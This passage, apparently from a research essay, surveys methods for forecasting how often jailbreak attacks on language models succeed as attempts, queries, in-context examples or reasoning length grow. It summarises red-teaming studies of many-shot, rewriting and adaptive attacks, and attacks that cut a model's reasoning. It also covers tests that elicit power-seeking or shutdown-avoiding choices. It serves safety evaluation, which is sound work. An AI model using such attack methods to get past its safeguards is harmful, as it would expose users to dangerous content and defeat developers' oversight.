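| $\alpha$ | ASR@1,000 | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 780,000 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 39,000 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 8,800 |

An evaluator who isn't sure whether $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.4 can still predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within a few percentage points. But their estimate of how many attempts it takes to reach 95% changes by a factor of almost 90 depending on which value they use.

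The same law applies to a single request that a model has refused 500 times. If $\alpha=0.3$, the share of requests still unanswered halves between 500 and 5,000 attempts. So if the request is typical of the test set, there is about a 50% chance that the model will answer it by attempt 5,000.

To estimate $\alpha$, Feng and colleagues count the successes on each request and find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. Fitting a distribution matters most for requests with no successes. If the chance of success per attempt, $p$, is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts, yet the attack is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000. The paper's baseline treats each measured rate as the true rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes will never succeed.

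### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues used three attacks: random changes to the text, a language model trained to add text to a request, and another trained to rewrite the request. Each attack targeted GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two judges scored the answers. The next table shows success rates at 1,000 attempts, as scored by one of the judges, alongside forecasts made from 100 attempts per request.

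| Attack | Target | Measured | Anchored estimator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Added text | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

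The anchored estimator's average error was 1.66 points across all 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but 1.66 is the average of the reported results.) This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, although in several cases the success rate was so close to 100% that a large error was hardly possible. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, the same bias that Hughes and colleagues saw.

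An error that is small in percentage points can also be a large relative error in the attack's failure rate. When the rewriting attack targeted GPT-4.1-mini, its measured failure rate was 0.03% and the forecast was 0.29%, about ten times too high. This error hardly matters for judging whether the model is safe against the attack, since it clearly isn't. It matters more as a test of the formula, because an error in the exponent first becomes obvious in the few requests on which the attack still fails.

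The forecasts of the number of attempts needed for 95% success were also fairly close. From 200 attempts, the team predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases, and measured 484, 320 and 223. These extrapolations are too short to test forecasts like 39,000, and one prediction, 197, lies within the 200 attempts already measured.

In real data, the number of attempts often varies between requests, so Feng and colleagues also tested this case. From an average of 50 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 200 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini with errors of 0.3 to 5.8 points, compared with 8 to 20 for the baseline. With so few attempts, calculating the curve from both fitted parameters worked better than anchoring it to a measured point. Anchoring was slightly better in the longer extrapolations.

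In another test, they fitted the distribution to some of the requests and predicted the success rate on the full set. The average error was 1.7 points with all 159 requests, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. In their simulations, going from 50 to 1,000 attempts per request barely improved the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, while adding requests kept improving them. An evaluator who already has 50 attempts per request should therefore spend any extra budget mostly on new requests.

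Kazdan and colleagues found another way to make better use of a limited number of attempts. Their method always makes the next attempt on a request with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest requests determine the end of the curve. In simulations, this helped most when a few requests were much harder than the rest.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and that each request's $p$ stays fixed. These assumptions fail if an attacker learns from each refusal or a company blocks an account after repeated attempts. The Beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed. In an extension, Feng and colleagues add a share $\pi$ of requests that never succeed, so the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. With 100 attempts per request, an evaluator can't distinguish such requests from ones that succeed once in a million attempts.

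### Whether the exponent stays fixed

Both teams' forecasts tended to be too low, which could happen if the exponent rises as attempts accumulate. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that it does. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which gives fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. The last failures therefore disappear faster than under any fixed power law.

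Biroli tested this on 400 harmful requests with two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the weights. In one test, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and showed no sign of settling.

He fitted the competing formulas to variations numbered up to 100 and used them to forecast failure rates at up to 10,000. His formula was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. Feng and colleagues' formula was wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. His formula still did better when he used stricter judges.

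This is good evidence that the exponent isn't fixed for this attack, but the practical gain is less clear. On the smaller model, the two formulas were equally accurate until fewer than one request in 1,000 was still failing, and after that they differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The fit also used 30,000 answers per request (300 for each of 100 variations). That is three times as many as it took to measure the result at 10,000 attempts, so the method didn't save any sampling in this test.

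The choice of judge also affects the absolute numbers. When people checked answers from the smaller model, only 14% of those the main judge marked as harmful were harmful. A stricter judge was right 79% of the time. With the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded, and the fitted formula can only bound how hard those requests are.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different change of shape. Success grew slowly, as a power law, in ordinary sampling but exponentially when an attacker injected text into the prompt. Biroli suggests that exponential growth can occur simply because the test set is running out of requests. In the table of three requests above, once only the hardest request remains, the average failure rate falls at the same exponential rate as that request's failure rate.

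In Biroli's data, the switch came later when the test set had more requests, as this explanation predicts. But he didn't test prompt injection, so Halder and colleagues' result may have another cause. An evaluator can check by repeating the fit on random subsets of the requests. If the curve bends earlier in smaller subsets, the bend comes from the test set and shouldn't go into a forecast for other requests.

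The formula may also depend on what an evaluator counts as effort. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack, including attacks that refine their prompts as they go, by the computing resources they use. It proposes a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. This curve may suit attacks that improve between attempts, since the argument from independent attempts doesn't apply to them.

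### From a small test to a deployed model

Users of a deployed model also send requests that the evaluator never tested, and one of these may be much more dangerous than anything in the test set. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from each query's *elicitation probability* ($p$ above), which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. The risk from new queries depends on those with the highest probabilities, whereas Feng and colleagues' forecasts depend mainly on the queries with the lowest, because those are the last to succeed.

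Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and wants to predict the worst of 100,000. They need the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 exceeds, which is probably higher than any they measured. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare maxima such as floods, shows that the upper ends of many different distributions have similar shapes. Jones and colleagues use one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution.

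They first convert each elicitation probability to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is a straight line in $\psi$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is equivalent to

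$$-\log Q(n)=c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ come from the fit. This is another power law, with the number of queries on the horizontal axis.

In the following example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts.

| One query in | $-\log Q$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
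| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log Q$ by two-thirds. The developer has probably never seen a harmful answer in testing, but can expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce one about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a keyword in it. They made three kinds of forecast and compared them with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors.

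| Forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

The tail fit is the better method because the bell curve mostly describes typical queries, which contribute little to the risk. The tail fit's average error, a factor of 50, is still large, though partly because of a minority of very poor forecasts. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000. The tail fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

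Most of these probabilities were tiny, so multiplying them by even a large factor changed them by less than two percentage points. A smaller experiment was closer to what a developer would want to know. The team sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

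The method also worked on behaviour that no one was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases where a forecast matters most, those in which no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

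Forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend a testing budget. One experiment used them to choose between a few queries written by an expensive model and many written by a cheap one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that usually won. When the options differed by more than a hundredfold, it was right 79% of the time.

These tests used at most 90,000 new queries, or 500,000 when the researchers drew repeatedly from the same pool, whereas a widely used model can receive billions a day. The line through ten points must therefore extend thousands of times further than anyone has checked. The new queries also came from the same source as the test queries. If attackers find a new kind of query, the tail fitted to the old queries is little help in predicting its effect, however good the fit.

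### From known models to new ones

All the forecasts so far require measurements of the model in question. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) instead use a general test of ability to predict how well an attack will work on a new model. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The team tested more than 500 pairings of attacker and target, in which one language model attacked another with methods that mimic human testers.

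They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. If the attacker scores $s_a$ and the target scores $s_t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{s_a}{1-s_a}-\log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

The gap is zero when the two score equally and negative when the target scores higher. For each target, they fitted a straight line between the gap and the log-odds of a successful attack. The median line over 29 targets is

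$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

An attacker with the same benchmark score as its target succeeds on 31% of requests, and the success rate reaches 50% at a gap of about 0.46. Predicting the success rate against a new target is a case of transfer that requires only one new measurement, the target's benchmark score.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the line to forecast how well human testers would do, assuming a person scores 89.8% on the benchmark. The table shows the median line's predictions.

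| Target's score | Predicted success of human testers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this is right, human testers will find fewer weaknesses as models improve, and a low success rate will increasingly reflect the testers' limits rather than the model's safety. A more capable attacking model could still succeed where the testers failed.

I wouldn't rely on the lower rows, however. A multiple-choice score may be a poor measure of how inventive a person is at getting round refusals, and people can work together or use language models themselves. Near the top of the benchmark, small differences in score also produce large differences in the gap. A rise from 95% to 98% reduces the predicted success rate fivefold, but a few errors in the answer key could account for a three-point rise.

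Targets with the same benchmark score can also differ in how much safety training they have had. Some early Llama models lay far from the general pattern. If a new model's line were one unit of log-odds above the median, an equally capable attacker would succeed 55% of the time, compared with 14% if it were one unit below. A short test of the new model could show which case applies, but its benchmark score can't.

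The number of attempts also matters. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, random changes to the text succeeded on about 90% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. This attack doesn't require a capable attacker, so being far more capable than the attacker gives the target little protection against someone who can keep trying.

No one appears to have tested the fitted line on models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacking model through self-play, meaning that it practises against a defending model. The attacks try to make the defender break its developer's instructions rather than answer a harmful request. They succeeded clearly more often when the attacker could use more computing power, whether it made independent attempts or learned from earlier ones.

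This shows that success can change a lot while both models stay the same, though it doesn't contradict the line. Training an attacker for this job may also make it much more effective without raising its score on academic questions. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that trained attackers could depart from their curve. For a developer in 2026, the line is probably most useful as a rough prediction for ordinary attackers, to compare with a direct test.

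### What each forecast holds fixed

The methods answer different questions, and each is valid only while certain conditions stay the same.

| Method | What changes | What must stay the same | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Attempts per request | Model, attack, judge and type of request | Share of requests answered at least once |
| Jones and colleagues | Number of queries | Model and source of the queries | Highest elicitation probability, or the chance of any harmful answer |
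| Panfilov and colleagues | Attacker and target | Type of attack and effort spent | Success rate against a new target |

Forecasts over in-context examples likewise hold the model, the mix of examples and the number of attempts fixed, but an attacker can change several of these at once. Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using only random changes to the prompt, and 274 when they added many-shot jailbreaking. An evaluator who had measured only the random changes would have forecast 6,000, even with a perfect fit.

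In principle, the log-odds formulas could predict such combinations. Examples in the prompt would raise each request's $p$, and the distribution of the new probabilities would give the curve over attempts. But the prediction requires knowing how much the examples raise $p$ for the hardest requests, and the in-context curves in earlier sections are nearly all averages over requests. If examples help mainly with requests that were already easy, they will raise ASR@1 a lot and ASR@1,000 very little. Measuring $p$ for each request at two or three prompt lengths would show whether this happens.

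## Checking a forecast and seeing where it fails

A forecast can be wrong because the evaluator extrapolated the wrong curve. Checking the curve against data left out of the fit can reveal this error. A forecast can also go out of date because the model, its safeguards or its attackers have changed since the measurements. These changes are harder to catch, since the forecast may have passed every check before they happened.

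### How to test a forecast

1. Write down the prediction before running the longer test. Record the model version, prompt format, attack, judge, mix of requests and formula.
2. Fit the formula to the short end of the curve and keep the far end for the check.
3. Fit at least two formulas that bend differently, and compare them with a naive baseline.
4. Report the error as a number of examples or attempts, as well as the NRMSE.
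5. State an interval that allows for a wrong formula as well as for sampling error.

An evaluator can hold out the far end of the curve, and can also hold out some of the requests to test whether the forecast applies beyond one test set. Biroli did both. When he fitted his formula to half of the requests, using the stricter judges, it predicted the failure rate on the other half to within a factor of 1.05 to 1.17. The Beta formula from Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

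The check should also cover extrapolations of several lengths, since errors can grow with longer ones. When Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially over longer extrapolations. The evaluator should also count underestimates separately, as they did.

A small example shows why it helps to compare a forecast with those from other formulas. According to VentureBeat, adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100. Suppose an evaluator knew only the first two figures. The naive baseline gives every attempt a 4.7% chance of success, while the other two formulas pass through both known points.

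| Formula | Predicted success within 100 attempts | Predicted attempts to reach 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance every time | 99% | 21 |
| Beta distribution | 85% | 32 |
| Hughes and colleagues' formula | 68% | 68 |
| Measured | 63% | 100 |

The best forecast is only five percentage points too high, but it predicts 63% after about two-thirds of the attempts actually needed to reach that level. Reporting only the first column would hide this error. One case doesn't show that this formula is generally better. All three rows also assume that attempts are independent, which isn't true here because the attacks adapted as they went.

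Evaluators are most likely to get the interval wrong. Feng and colleagues, for example, derive intervals that cover uncertainty about the exponent, but they assume that the Beta distribution is right.

### Two curves that agree at 16 examples

Suppose a suppressed behaviour starts with log-odds of −6.9, a probability of 0.1%, and 16 examples add 1.76 to the log-odds. If the evidence grows linearly, each example adds 0.11, and the crossover to a probability above 50% comes at about 63 examples. If the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples, $n$, the total added is $0.44\sqrt{n}$. This also gives 1.76 at 16 examples, but the crossover comes at about 247.

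| Examples | Linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.24% |
| 16 | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| 32 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 48 | 16% | 2.1% |
| 64 | 53% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 100% | 53% |

At 4 examples, an evaluator who can only sample replies would need roughly 10,000 of them to tell the curves apart. Access to the model's probabilities makes this much easier, because the evaluator can directly compare the NLLs, which are 6.5 and 6.0.

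If the evaluator underestimates the evidence per example by 20%, the linear forecast moves from 63 to 79 examples and the square-root forecast from 247 to 386. The square-root forecast moves more because each later example adds less evidence. Both forecasts are now too late, which is dangerous because the behaviour returns before the evaluator expects it.

With an error of up to 20% either way, the linear formula gives a range of 52 to 79 examples and the square-root formula gives 172 to 386. These ranges don't overlap, so an evaluator who fits only one formula can report a fairly narrow interval that misses the true crossover. A range that covers both formulas runs from 52 to 386 examples.

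That range is too wide to rely on, but testing prompts with 48 examples would narrow it. Of 100 sampled replies, about 16 should be harmful if the evidence grows linearly and about 2 if it grows as the square root, so the test would show which of the two curves is closer. It would also take far less compute than testing prompts with hundreds of examples.

How much the two curves disagree also depends on the rate of harmful replies being forecast. A developer might act once 1% of replies were harmful, which the linear curve predicts at 21 examples and the square-root curve at 28. Both numbers are close to the measured range, so the choice of formula hardly matters. A low threshold is easier to forecast than the crossover, and the forecast is more useful to a developer.

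### When new training changes the slope

Fine-tuning can change the slope of a fitted scaling law as well as its intercept, so an evaluator can't safely update an old forecast by measuring a single point after each round of training. On Ackerman and Panickssery's insult test, fine-tuning changed the slope of the logarithm of the NLL from −0.013 to 0.001. With 48 examples in the prompt, the share of replies that the judges called inappropriate fell from 96–97% to 0–3%. Anthropic's 2024 results had suggested that safety training raises the intercept and leaves the slope alone, in which case a single point would be enough.

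On one set of harmful requests the slope became clearly positive, at 0.010, so further examples made the harmful answer less likely. On another it stayed negative, at −0.011. A curve fitted before this training would have predicted a crossover on all four data sets, but after the training only the slope of −0.011 still implied one.

Whether the slope changes seems to depend on the content of the training. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the model didn't generalise beyond its training set unless the training data included attacks with made-up speaker tags. Two rounds of training with the same purpose can therefore affect the curve differently. An evaluator has to repeat the measurements at several prompt lengths and may have to choose the formula again, since DPO made every formula fit worse on the synthetic models.

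Curves of success over repeated attempts can also change shape. Biroli fitted his formula to Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction tuning. For a typical request, the chance of a harmful answer per attempt fell from about 49% to 1.2%. The spread between requests, measured in natural logarithms, grew from 0.32 to 1.76. A larger spread makes success rise more slowly late in the curve. Some of the difference may come from the attack, because he set the strength of its random noise separately for each model.

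### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and the developer or user can often set its length. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different amounts of reasoning. In some tests, the examples were meant to make the model give wrong answers to maths problems. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

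A crossover measured with little reasoning is therefore weak evidence about where it would fall for the same model with a lot of reasoning. The results are success rates for combinations of attack length and reasoning, not fitted curves, so they don't show whether reasoning changes the slope or only the intercept. The effect also wasn't always in one direction. For one of the attacker's goals, a little reasoning made the attack more successful at first, probably because the model needed some to follow the pattern in the examples.

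Reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time when the team rephrased them in the past tense, and more reasoning had no clear benefit. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because it is often unclear whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules, which longer reasoning can't fix. Rephrasing alone raised the success rate about as much as adding many examples might, so a forecast for one wording may not hold for another.

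*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 12 open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of instructions hidden in its input when it could reason for 100 tokens, and about 75% when it could reason for 16,000. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

The trend reversed when the researchers also counted harmful text in the reasoning, which some services show to users. Robustness to harmful requests then fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning got longer. Each extra token, like each extra attempt, is another chance for harmful text to appear.

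The benefit of reasoning also differs between models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, so an evaluator can't measure the effect on one model and subtract it from another's curve. Attackers can also try to remove the protection by making the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 examples with a prompt that did this, and the attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A forecast should record how much reasoning the model used, as well as the reasoning setting.

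### Filters, judges and requests

A company can change the curve without changing the model. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the filter that strips official speaker tags almost eliminated harmful replies at the longest prompts on three of the four data sets. They suspect this was partly because Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to understand the attacker's substitute tags. If so, the filter would help a larger model less, and an evaluator who predicted its effect from a small model would be too optimistic.

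Testing a filter only on short prompts can also mislead. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* adds one example of a refusal to each prompt, but the prompts in its tests averaged about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, while several of the models accept 128,000 or more.

A filter's effect on a curve over repeated attempts depends on what the filter blocks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest attack used another model to search through variations of each prompt and drop the unpromising ones. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Among attempts that got a reply, though, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. Most of the gap arose because Fable 5 returned no reply to 44% of attempts.

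If a filter blocks 44% of attempts at random, an attacker needs about 1.8 times as many attempts, and the curve keeps its shape. If it always blocks the same 44% of requests, the success rate can never exceed 56%. Both cases give the same success rate after one attempt, so an evaluator has to repeat the blocked requests to tell them apart.

The choice of judge can change the result even more than the choice of filter. Franco gave the same 6,840 apparently successful attempts to judge models from five companies. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of them and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. He counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of the five judges confirmed it.

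An evaluator can't correct for a change of judge with a single conversion factor. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes flagged during one attack on Opus 4.8, and 93.8% of those a different model flagged during the tree search on Fable 5.1. If a judge's errors vary this much between conditions, they could also vary along a curve and change its slope.

In Biroli's results, one automatic judge marked 4.4% of replies as harmful, while another marked only 0.3% of the same replies. An ordinary power law missed the measured failure rates by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the choice of labels. When people checked a sample, they judged 3% of the replies that both judges had passed to be harmful. If that rate holds for all such replies, the judges missed more harmful replies than they caught. The interval is wide, from 1% to 9%, but two automatic judges can clearly agree on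 a wrong label.

Changing the mix of requests can move the average just as far. When Franco rewrote requests once to make them more persuasive, 7.6% succeeded against Fable 5.1 overall, compared with 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on where the model is used. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that operated a graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. No curve fitted to the coding results could have predicted these rates, because the coding results contained no successes.

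### Attackers who adapt

In Franco's tests, fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, out of about 47,000 on each. Attacks revised in response to refusals succeeded far more often, usually within one or two revisions, and further revisions helped little. This pattern looks quite different from the slow power law that independent attempts produce. A forecast based on thousands of fixed attempts would therefore have been wrong about both how often the revised attacks succeed and how their success rate changes with more tries.

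Even among attacks that don't adapt, a short test can misidentify the most dangerous one. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a trained attacking model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The slope also varied with the attack, target and judge. Hughes and colleagues found similar slopes for many models under their own attack, so reusing a slope is more reasonable when only the target changes.

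Newer versions of a model don't necessarily resist attacks better. Across the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models, the success rate was 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on the later Fable 5.1. Extrapolating from the first two models would have predicted an even lower rate for the third. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate rose less than twofold for the tree search but about 18-fold for persuasion, so no single shift in the curve would have corrected the forecast for both attacks. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

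### When a forecast can replace the test

A developer can reasonably skip the full test when every plausible formula leads to the same decision, the method has already worked over a similar distance on similar models, and none of the conditions above has changed. For example, suppose the developer wants to know whether a defence keeps attack success below 50% within 1,000 attempts, and a forecast from 100 attempts gives 90%. Feng and colleagues' average error over that distance was under two percentage points, so the developer can start improving the defence without running the test. If the forecast were 48%, they would have to run it.

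For in-context examples, the two curves that agree at 16 examples lead to different decisions depending on the context window. If the window holds 1,000 examples, both curves predict that the behaviour will return, and the developer can act without confirming exactly how many examples it takes. If the window holds 128, the curves disagree, and the developer should use the forecast only to choose which experiment to run, in this case the one with 48 examples.

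A forecast that the crossover lies outside the window is no reason to skip a test at the window's full length. For a window that holds 40 examples, both curves put the crossover beyond the window, but the linear curve still gives a 7.5% chance of a harmful reply at 40 examples. Someone who tried ten times, with the same independent chance each time, would have a more than 50% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

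A false alarm leads to some extra testing or training, while a false reassurance can lead the developer to put an unsafe model into use. An evaluator who trusted the square-root curve would expect about 33 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts with 64 examples each. If the linear curve were right, there would be about 530.

Those replies may also be almost as capable as the model's ordinary ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of several Claude models on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, but the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The team recommends that developers arguing that a frontier model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it much less capable. A forecast that a model is safe therefore needs stronger evidence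 than one that it isn't, and a direct test is more worthwhile for more capable models.
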